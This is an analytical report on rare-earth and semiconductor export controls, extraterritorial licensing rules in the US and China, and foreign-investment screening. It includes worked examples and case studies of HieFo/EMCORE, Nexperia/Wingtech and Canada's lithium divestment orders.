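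The two governments have described the deal differently from the start. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to supply American users, and called this the "de facto removal" of China's controls. The Chinese notices contain no such commitment. MOFCOM confirmed in December 2025 that it had approved some general licences, but did not publish how many or for whom. Much of the later quarrel over rare earths comes from the difference between the American announcement and the Chinese notices.

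### Shipments, prices and stopped factories

New licence requirements have usually caused a sudden drop in exports. Chinese customs recorded no exports of unprocessed gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month of licensing, after about 5 tonnes of gallium and 9 tonnes of germanium in July. The April 2025 controls had a similar effect on magnets, of which China normally exported around 5,000 tonnes a month.

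| 2025 | Magnet exports, all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | 353 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |
| August | 6,146 | 590 |
| September | 5,774 | 421 |

Total exports were back to normal by July, after American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June and China agreed to speed up approvals. Exports to the United States also recovered, but then fell by almost a third between July and September while total exports rose slightly.

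China exported 1,700 tonnes of rare earths and related products to the United States in June 2026, 49% less than in June 2025, according to a Beijing university report cited in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). Exports to Japan fell 43.8% to 1,600 tonnes, while exports to the Netherlands rose 121.4% to 1,400 tonnes.

Rotterdam is a large transit port, so some of the Dutch shipments probably went on to other countries. The percentages imply that the United States and Japan together received about 2,900 tonnes less than a year earlier, while the Netherlands received about 770 tonnes more. Even if all the extra Dutch tonnage had gone on to the United States or Japan, it would have made up only about a quarter of their decline.

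Customs totals can also be misleading because they combine goods that need an export licence with goods that don't. In May 2025, China's exports of rare-earth metals and compounds rose 23% from the month before, while its magnet exports fell by more than half. By weight, the metals and compounds are mostly light elements such as cerium and lanthanum, which need no licence. The magnet figures combine magnets with and without dysprosium, so a 49% fall in total tonnage could mean a much larger fall in dysprosium exports, or hardly any.

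Customs officers also do not record who finally uses the goods, and they count a magnet exported inside a motor as a motor. After the near-ban of December 2024, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither country mines much antimony. Customs data also exclude licence applications that MOFCOM refused, or that exporters withdrew or never made because they expected a refusal.

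Business surveys fill some of this gap, but they need careful reading. On 4 June 2025 CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, reported that companies had filed hundreds of applications since early April and that MOFCOM had approved about a quarter. That share does not by itself show obstruction, because no application had yet passed the legal deadline for a decision. Even an application that MOFCOM accepted on 7 April, the first working day after the controls began, was not due for a decision until about 11 June because of public holidays in May and at the start of June.

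By that September, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had raised more than 140 applications with MOFCOM on behalf of its members. No more than about a quarter had succeeded, though many were past the deadline. This sample probably exaggerates the problem, because companies that get their licences on time have no reason to ask the chamber for help.

In November 2025 the price-reporting firm Argus put the price of yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound used in chip factories, at about $270 a kilogram in Europe, about 45 times its January level. The same material cost about $7 a kilogram in China. Normally, traders would buy in China and sell in Europe until the prices met. Freight costs far less than the $263 difference, so something else was stopping the trade, and China's export licence requirement is the obvious explanation.

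Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked parts containing rare-earth magnets, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan the same month. CLEPA reported that several European production lines had shut down. The stoppages were mostly short, but they show how quickly a shortage of a cheap part can reach an assembly line, and that carmakers held only a few weeks' stock of something they could buy from almost nobody else.

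### China's reasons and the American complaint

MOFCOM says the controls are meant to protect national security and meet international obligations such as preventing the spread of weapons. These reasons are plausible because the materials have military uses. For example, missiles and fighter aircraft use samarium-cobalt magnets, and military radar uses gallium. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, adds in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the controls help prevent greater global instability.

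Zhou also describes the latest pause as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in talks with Washington. Security concerns alone do not explain such a pause well. If gallium sales to American companies endangered China in December 2024, it is hard to see why they would be safe for two months at a time during tariff talks. The ban on military users is easier to defend on security grounds, and China has kept it in force throughout.

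American officials say the minerals are arriving too slowly. On 6 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to demand that China honour its commitments on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about new American trade restrictions. A summit in September had made no progress on the mineral controls, Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

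In a television interview on 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Greer said the two countries had once planned six-month extensions but chose two months because of doubts about compliance. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that a longer extension depends largely on whether the United States gets rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". Greer also said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests about licences.

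Neither the US nor China has published how many tonnes China is supposed to deliver, so outsiders can't check whether it has met its commitment. The vagueness suits both governments, because the US can declare the deliveries sufficient whenever it wants an extension, and China can cite any increase as compliance.

### Slow administration or deliberate rationing?

Export totals are weak evidence of whether MOFCOM is slow or is holding minerals back on purpose. Suppose American companies apply for 100 tonnes of dysprosium magnets every month. If each application takes three months, exports fall to zero for three months and then return to 100 tonnes a month. If MOFCOM has only enough staff to process applications for 60 tonnes a month, exports stay at 60 tonnes and the backlog grows by 40 tonnes a month, reaching 480 tonnes after a year. The monthly figures would be the same if MOFCOM had secretly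 decided to release only 60 tonnes a month.

Records of individual applications could help distinguish between the last two cases. If the licensing office is overworked, a maker of car-window motors in Ohio should wait about as long as one in Bavaria that orders the same magnets. If the Ohio company regularly waits longer, or receives 60 tonnes after asking for 100, understaffing is a poor explanation. The comparison has to involve similar civilian buyers, because even an honest security policy would lead to more checks on a country with more arms manufacturers.

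The use of general licences is another test of whether MOFCOM is overworked or wants to keep leverage over buyers. One general licence can replace hundreds of single applications, so an overworked office would have good reason to grant them, while a ministry that wanted leverage would prefer to approve one shipment at a time. MOFCOM could answer much of the American complaint with little effort if it published how many general licences it has granted, and for which destinations.

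On the public evidence, slow administration probably explains a good deal of what happened in the spring of 2025. MOFCOM had put seven elements under control overnight, and exporters were filling in the forms for the first time. It is a much weaker explanation for late 2026, nineteen months after the controls began. Magnet exports had also returned to normal within weeks of the London talks, which suggests that the ministry could process a normal month's trade when its leaders wanted it to. (Some of those magnets needed no licence, so this is not conclusive.)

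Greer expects shipments to rise before the January deadline. A rise then would be further evidence that Beijing controls the pace, but it would not prove that Beijing had set a ceiling. Shipments could also rise because China's president asked a slow ministry to work faster.

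## Rules that follow goods and owners across borders

States use extraterritorial rules to control transactions between parties in other states. One notice in China's suspended October 2025 package would have required a Japanese motor maker to ask Beijing for permission to sell to a Korean customer. The United States has had such rules for decades. Governments base these rules on whether a product contains controlled parts or materials from their country, what technology was used to make it, or who owns the buyer. A single sale can involve all three, such as when a motor made in Osaka with American technology contains Chinese dysprosium and goes to a subsidiary of a company on a US blacklist.

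### How much American content counts

A foreign-made product with very little controlled American content is exempt under the "de minimis" rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the limit at 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran.

American parts count only if shipping them separately to the product's destination would require a licence. The exporter divides the total market value of these parts by the market price of the finished product.

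Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a measuring instrument for $100,000. It contains $18,000 of American sensors that need a licence for China and $30,000 of American parts that don't. For a sale to China, the controlled content is 18%, so the instrument is exempt from US rules. For a sale to Iran, the other American parts also count, which brings the total to 48%. If the company cut the price of the same instrument to $70,000, the controlled content for a sale to China would rise to 25.7% and US rules would apply.

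The limit on controlled American content is zero for some goods, including certain lithography machines going to advanced chip factories. Any such content brings these machines under US rules unless the exporting country controls them itself. That exception allowed the Netherlands to take over the licensing of ASML's older immersion machines in 2024.

### A chip made in Taiwan with American tools

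The de minimis rule would exempt many AI chips made in Taiwan because little of their content counts as American. Their memory is mostly Korean, and the rule does not count the American machines used to make them or the technology used to design or produce them.

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS has about ten versions of the rule for different goods, countries and buyers.

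Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip as powerful as the H200 for a German design company. The version for advanced chips works as follows:

1. **Product.** The chip's performance puts it on the US control list, so the rule can apply to it.
2. **Technology.** American design software may be enough. So may one "major component" of the factory, which means equipment essential to production or testing. An etching machine built in Malaysia counts if it is the product of the specified American technology.
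3. **Destination.** The rule applies to shipments to any country. BIS kept this worldwide scope in its rule of November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.
4. **Licence.** The chip is now subject to US export rules, but a particular sale may still not need a licence. The German company needs none to deliver the chip to a German carmaker's own data centre in Stuttgart. It needs one for a university in Shanghai, and BIS would presumably refuse.

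The designer, the foundry and the buyer are all non-American. To avoid the rule, the foundry would have to replace all the essential equipment and software that depends on the specified American technology, which is probably impossible today for a factory making the most advanced chips.

Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer. In 2020 BIS used one to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, including phone chips that were not on any control list.

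The version for chipmaking machines is broader in another way, because it covers a listed foreign machine that contains even one chip made with American tools, as almost every modern machine does. Many more Japanese and Dutch machines would need American licences for export to China if the United States had not exempted them.

### China's 0.1% rule

China first applied its export controls extraterritorially on 9 October 2025, according to *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, by the law firm White & Case. In *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025), the law firm Jones Day describes the measures as Chinese versions of the American de minimis and direct product rules.

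*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) requires foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before they export certain goods from one foreign country to another. The goods are magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules that contain such magnets, and "targets" (the slabs of metal from which chip factories deposit thin films). The notice covers them if controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value. It also covers goods made abroad with rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology from China, and the re-export of listed items produced in China.

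The percentage is a share of the value of the listed item, which may be a magnet, target, part or module. The rare earths that count toward it are samarium, dysprosium, gadolinium, terbium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, but not neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets.

For example, a Japanese company puts $20 worth of Chinese dysprosium into a magnet, the magnet into a motor, and the motor into a chipmaking machine.

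| Item exported from Japan | Price | Dysprosium as a share of price | Chinese licence under Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $200 | 10% | Needed |
| Motor | $5,000 | 0.4% | Needed |
| Complete machine | $2 million | 0.001% | Probably not needed |

Dysprosium worth $20 makes up less than 0.1% of a product's price once that price exceeds $20,000. Even if the machine had 50 of these motors, its dysprosium would be worth $1,000, or 0.05% of the machine's price. The company could therefore sell the machine to a Korean factory without Beijing's approval, but would need a licence to send a replacement motor.

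The answer for the complete machine is only "probably" because the notice is unclear. Its list includes parts and modules but not finished machines, while a model declaration in its appendix applies the 0.1% test to any larger item that "can be used independently". The machine passes under both readings. But an official could insist that the motor is still a controlled item when it crosses the border inside a machine, which would make 0.4% the relevant figure again.

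MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for military users and military purposes. It would decide case by case on items for AI research with potential military uses, and on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for both. Since licence applications reveal who buys what, these clauses could have given Beijing a detailed picture of the supply chains of TSMC, Samsung and their equipment makers.

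A ministry spokesperson called the scope of the controls limited and promised easier licensing, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). The list of goods is short, but so many motors contain dysprosium magnets that the controls would have affected a large number of companies. The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but the truce stopped them before then. Only the re-export rule for Chinese-made items took effect, and it was in force for about four weeks.

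### The American 50% rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, and BIS (2025) says it generally presumes it will refuse. Until September 2025 the restrictions applied to a listed company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it until BIS found that firm and listed it too.

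The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or through other firms. The US Treasury has long used the same test for financial sanctions. The rule affected companies such as Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent was on the list.

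In BIS's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns half of Company D. This report adds Companies E and F below.

| Company | Owners that count | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15% | 50% | Restricted |
| D | C 50% | 50% | Restricted |
| E | C 30%, A 20% | 50% | Restricted |
| F | A 49% | 49% | Not restricted, but a warning sign |

Once C is restricted, the rule counts its whole stake in another company. Multiplying the shares instead would give A and B only a quarter of D (half of a half). Small changes in ownership can therefore have large effects. If B sold one percentage point of C to an unlisted investor, A and B's combined stake in C would drop to 49%, and C, D and E would all become unrestricted.

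When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. In the example, A needs a licence for every item under US export rules and faces a presumption of denial, while B needs one only for listed items and gets case-by-case review. C is therefore treated like A, and would still be if B held 35% and A held 15%.

Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for mistakes even if they acted in good faith. If they know that a listed company owns part of a customer but not how much, they must find out, apply for a licence or qualify for an exception. Ownership is hard to trace for private companies in countries that publish little about it. BIS expected the change to the Entity List to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. That seems low for such a broad rule, though many exporters would probably drop a customer rather than apply for a licence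 they expected BIS to refuse.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after China agreed to suspend its October measures, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when China's suspension also ends. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will return unchanged, because the agency has not yet acted on the public comments it received.

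The suspension does not affect the separate controls on AI chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Those apply whether or not anyone in the ownership chain is on the Entity List.

### The two systems compared

| | United States | China (Notice 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulation of 2024 |
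| Content | Over 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few destinations; zero for some goods | At least 0.1% of the listed item's value |
| Technology | Specified American technology, software or essential equipment | Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Ownership | 50%, adding listed owners together | 50% held by a listed parent |
| Exemptions | Licence exceptions; affiliates that BIS excludes; some goods that allies control themselves | Emergency medicine and disaster relief, if the exporter notifies MOFCOM within 10 working days |
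| Enforcement | Fines, prison, checks abroad, loss of American supplies | Fines, declarations passed from seller to buyer, loss of Chinese supplies |
| Early December 2026 | Content and technology rules in force; 50% rule suspended | Suspended |

China's system is less strict than its low content threshold makes it look. The threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one, but Notice 61 applies only to a short list of magnets, targets and parts, while the American de minimis rule applies to foreign products of almost every kind. The United States also has the direct product rule, which has no minimum percentage.

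The ownership tests also differ. Notice 61 refers to subsidiaries and branches in which a listed parent holds at least 50%, and does not mention combining several owners' stakes. If China had listed A and B, the notice would probably not have covered Company C.

Enforcement would be harder for China than for the United States. No test can reliably trace mixed metal, so MOFCOM would have to rely on the declarations in which each seller tells the next buyer what share of an item's value comes from controlled Chinese rare earths. It could cut off supplies to a foreign company that lied, but that threat works only while the company needs Chinese material. BIS also struggles to trace goods, but it has officers abroad and years of practice, and few large technology companies can manage without American suppliers or customers.

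### When a company cannot obey both

A company that needs licences from both Washington and Beijing can obey both laws by waiting until it has both licences or by cancelling the sale. It cannot obey both only if one law forbids the sale and the other forbids refusing it. Blocking laws, which prohibit companies from obeying certain foreign measures, can create such a conflict.

China introduced two legal measures against foreign restrictions in 2021. Under Ministry of Commerce rules issued that January, the ministry can order Chinese companies and citizens not to comply with a foreign measure that wrongly stops them from trading with a third country, though they can ask for an exemption. The broader Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June, forbids any organisation to carry out, or help carry out, another state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations,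 and lets them sue for damages in Chinese courts.

Suppose a German company with a factory in Suzhou supplies Chinese Company C with sensors that are subject to US rules. If the 50% rule returns in January, the supplier will need an American licence to continue and will probably not get one. If it sells anyway, it risks being fined and put on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American parts. If it stops, C could sue in China, where a court could seize the supplier's factory. The Chinese court might decide that an export control is not a "discriminatory restrictive measure", but the supplier could not count on that. It also could not defend itself in the United States by arguing that Chinese law required the sale, because under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, complying with foreign law does not relieve anyone of their duties under US law.

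The EU's own Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with listed American laws and lets them recover losses those laws cause. It would not help this company because the list, which was aimed at sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, does not include the chip controls.

Experience with the Statute also suggests that blocking laws add to a company's risks more than they protect it. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but must prove that it was not obeying the American sanctions if the evidence suggests it was. The court also told German judges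 to consider whether continuing the contract would do the company disproportionate harm.

The German sensor maker can urge C to ask BIS for an exclusion from the 50% rule, or let the contract expire and decline to renew it for ordinary commercial reasons. It can also design one line of sensors without American technology for its Chinese customers and another without Chinese rare earths for everyone else. A large manufacturer may be able to afford both lines, but a small one may have to give up one of the markets.

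## Screening foreign buyers of chip and mineral companies

Export licensing can keep a chip from a rival, but it does not stop the rival from buying the company that makes the chip. Governments therefore review foreign purchases of domestic firms or assets, a process called inbound screening. (Some also limit what their own investors may buy abroad.) Governments worry that a foreign buyer will gain control of the company, access to its technology or influence over its supply. A buyer with control can replace the managers, move production or close a plant. A buyer with access to the technology can learn to make the product elsewhere. An investor can also influence who gets the product without having control or any technical secrets.

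### How a small stake can direct supply

A foreign buyer can secure most of a mine's output while owning few of its shares, so ownership statistics can understate its influence. Suppose a lithium company needs money to open a mine that will produce 20,000 tonnes a year. A foreign refiner buys 9% of the shares and signs an offtake agreement, a contract to buy future output, for 80% of production over ten years. The refiner cannot outvote the other shareholders and may not have a board seat, but it has first claim on 16,000 tonnes a year. In a shortage, all other buyers have to compete for the remaining 4,000.

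Screening laws cover share purchases better than contracts. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the European Union's new screening law, recognises that an investor may influence a company through contracts, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships". But the law counts a deal as a foreign investment only if the investor provides capital. If a foreign refiner signed an agreement to buy lithium without investing in the producer, the deal would probably fall outside the law, even though the refiner would get the same lithium as if it had invested.

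### A US review from start to finish

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign buyers of American businesses. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy. It covers deals that give the buyer control, and some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

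On 30 April 2024, HieFo, a US-registered company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the chip business of the New Jersey company EMCORE, including a factory. The business made indium phosphide chips, which are used in lasers that send data through optical fibre. Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026) gives the price as just $2.92 million, but CFIUS has no minimum price for the deals it reviews.

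Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory in certain cases where a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business, or where the business makes export-controlled technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. HieFo did not file before the purchase, and filed only after a CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals investigated, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. Buyers who skip a voluntary filing remain at risk because the power to call in a deal never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

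A buyer can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which has longer time limits:

| Stage of a full notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|
| Review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if CFIUS still has concerns | 45 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| Decision by the President, if CFIUS refers the case | 15 days |

These add up to 120 days, but the clock starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice, and it stops during government shutdowns. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* advises companies to allow three and a half to five months, including preparation. Companies that run out of time can withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the clock. They did so with 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

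CFIUS can clear a deal with or without conditions. It might, for example, require the buyer to keep foreign staff away from certain designs or to continue supplying American customers. If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who alone can prohibit it. Few deals reach the President. CFIUS reviewed 207 notices in 2025 and investigated 114 of them, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics Findings Analysis*. Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or they rejected the ones it proposed.

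On 2 January 2026, President Trump prohibited HieFo's purchase of assets from EMCORE, twenty months after the sale. CFIUS had identified two risks, access to EMCORE's know-how and diversion of its chips away from the United States. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* gives HieFo 180 days to sell everything it bought. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 July 2026 unless CFIUS extended it. Until HieFo sells, it must report to CFIUS every week, keep outsiders away from the technology and admit government inspectors. CFIUS can object to the new buyer.

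HieFo must also hand over or destroy its copies of EMCORE's intellectual property. But former EMCORE managers founded HieFo, and an order cannot remove technical knowledge that people already have, such as how to grow a crystal.

Even a presidential order to sell a company may not produce a sale. In July 2025 Trump gave Suirui, a Chinese company, 120 days to sell Jupiter, an American business it had owned for more than five years. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department sued both companies in February 2026, alleging that the sale had not happened. This was the department's first lawsuit to enforce such an order.

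### The UK, Canada, Japan and the EU

Japan's parliament passed its latest reform of foreign investment screening on 29 May 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan OKs Bill to Establish Japan’s Version of CFIUS* (2026) describes a new committee drawn from several ministries. The comparison with CFIUS, the US screening committee, is a little loose because the finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the industry still decide. According to Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026), they must now consult the prime minister, the foreign minister and others when they judge that a security question requires it.

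The reform also lets Japan screen some indirect purchases. Under the old rules, if a Chinese company bought a Singaporean firm that owned part of a Japanese maker of chip materials, Japan had nothing to review because the Japanese shares did not change hands. Screening will extend to purchases of 50% or more of the votes in such a foreign holding company, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan major amendments to FEFTA's FDI provisions promulgated* (2026). Asaoka, Shimada and colleagues (2026) report in *"J-CFIUS" reforms are here* that the joint review by ministries is already in force. The amendments must take effect before 5 June 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026).

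The new EU regulation requires every member state to screen foreign investments, which some did not do before. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. From then on, foreign buyers will need permission before they invest in a company that works on semiconductor technology. The definition covers design software, factories, packaging, chipmaking machines, wafers and specialty chemicals, and simple components as well as advanced processors. Buyers will also need permission to invest in companies that explore for, mine, process, recycle or stockpile any of the EU's "strategic" raw materials, such as gallium, lithium and magnet rare earths.

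The regulation also covers foreign buyers who act through a European subsidiary. If a Chinese-owned company in Germany bid for a French gallium refiner, France would have to screen the bid. But the screening requirement does not apply to new plants. A Chinese company could build a lithium refinery in a member state without permission unless that country's own law required it.

| | UK | Canada | Japan | EU regulation |
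|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A cabinet minister | The cabinet, advised by the industry minister | Finance ministry and the industry's own ministry | Each member state; the Commission only gives opinions |
| When a buyer must file | Stakes above 25% in sensitive sectors | Purchases of control; a 2024 law adds earlier filing in sectors that regulations name | Stakes of 1% or more in listed companies in sensitive sectors, with exemptions for passive investors | Investments that give a real say in a company in a listed sector |
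| Smaller stakes | Minister can review if the buyer gains material influence | Government can review a stake of any size | Exempt investors must stay out of management | Member states may set thresholds |
| Chips and minerals | Both covered | Strict policy on state-linked buyers of critical minerals | Both covered | Both covered, except new plants |
| Time limits | 30 working days, then up to 75 more | About 200 days, or longer by agreement | 30 days, extendable to five months | 45 days for the first review; no common limit for a full investigation |
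| Review after closing | Usually up to five years | Up to five years for small stakes nobody reported | New powers over certain investments | At least 24 months if the buyer failed to file; 15 months to five years where no permission was needed |
| Early December 2026 | In force | In force | Partly in force | Applies from January 2028 |

The EU regulation lets a government block or undo a deal only if no other measure would address the risk. The alternatives it lists include a commitment to supply a particular customer, which responds directly to the concern about supply and keeps the investor's money in the company.

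### Canada's lithium orders

On 2 November 2022 the Canadian government ordered three Chinese companies to sell their shares in small lithium exploration companies based in Canada. Sinomine owned about 5.7% of Power Metals, Chengze owned just under 20% of Lithium Chile, and Zangge owned a minority stake in Ultra Lithium. A few days earlier the government had announced that it would let state-linked foreign companies take control of critical-mineral businesses only in exceptional cases.

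None of the three investors had control, and the explorers had little technology that a Chinese lithium company would need, so the orders make sense only as protection for supply. This rationale fits Power Metals well, because Sinomine's investment came with the right to buy the lithium, caesium and tantalum from a deposit in Ontario. A very small shareholder could therefore have taken the whole output. An Australian company, Winsome Resources, later bought both the shares and the purchase rights.

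The other two cases are harder to defend on these grounds, because the companies' main lithium projects were in South America. Canada could not have reserved that lithium for Canadian factories, regardless of who owned the shares. The order removed a Chinese minority shareholder from Lithium Chile, a Canadian company, but in 2025 the company agreed to sell its main project, in Argentina, to another Chinese company for $175 million.

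The Canadian government was also inconsistent. In January 2022 it had let China's Zijin buy all of Neo Lithium, a Canadian company with a project in Argentina, without a full security review. It also let Sinomine keep the Tanco mine in Manitoba, which Sinomine had bought in 2019 and which was then Canada's only producing lithium mine. In the government's defence, acting before a mine opens is less disruptive than acting after a refinery in China has come to rely on it.

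### Nexperia: from a Chinese purchase to a Dutch order

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that mostly cost a few cents each. The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold it to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took control in 2019. The Netherlands had no general investment screening law until 2023. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and sent most of them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

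The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng stayed as chief executive. Zhang was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. On 29 September the United States published its 50% rule, which extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

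The next day, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant for emergencies, to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it feared that Wingtech would move European production to China, and denied that it was acting under American pressure. A day later, on 1 October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang. Managers at Nexperia had brought that case, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The court appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government says in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that the court decided independently of the minister, but Wingtech, which appealed, disputes that.

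### China's export block and the carmakers

In early October China blocked exports from the Dongguan plant. Carmakers around the world scrambled for supplies, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output elsewhere in North America. It later estimated that the shortage reduced that year's profit by about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion).

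China lifted the block after Trump and Xi met on 30 October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". Some early reports said that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia, but *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) had to correct this. The court's measures remained in force, so Zhang stayed suspended and Wingtech still could not vote its shares.

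By then the company had split. In late October the Dutch headquarters in Nijmegen had stopped direct wafer shipments to the Dongguan plant, saying the plant had not paid for them, and the plant's managers no longer took orders from headquarters. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into how Wingtech and Zhang had run Nexperia. The court cited a badly handled conflict of interest and broken agreements with the economy ministry, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. The judges also acknowledged that the split after their first ruling had severely disrupted production.

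### The rulings of 2026

The dispute then spread to Chinese courts. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The phrase comes from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, ITEC. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze affected shares in Chinese subsidiaries, not its daily business. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

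On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech had demanded all the shares in Nexperia's Dutch company, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation continued. Most of the court's orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The fines are capped at €100 million per order, which Wingtech would reach in 20 days at the daily rate, and at €300 million in total, less than a third of what Wingtech is claiming. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

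The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure that would leave it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are currently preparing such a division. Nexperia would benefit if Wingtech held only a minority stake, because the American 50% rule, if it returned in January, would not cover Nexperia as long as Wingtech and other listed companies owned less than half of it.

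### Acting after a sale

The preamble to the EU regulation argues that governments should screen sensitive deals in advance because intervening afterwards is burdensome and ineffective. The Nexperia case strongly supports screening in advance. After fourteen months, Wingtech controls the plants in China even though the Dutch court controls the votes in Nijmegen.

Nexperia's earlier dispute in Britain ended differently, with a forced sale. In November 2022 the British government ordered the company to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before. Nexperia sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million. Because the whole factory was in Britain, Nexperia could not have kept running it in defiance of the order. Intervening after a takeover seems to work when the assets are in the country and the technology is not the main concern.

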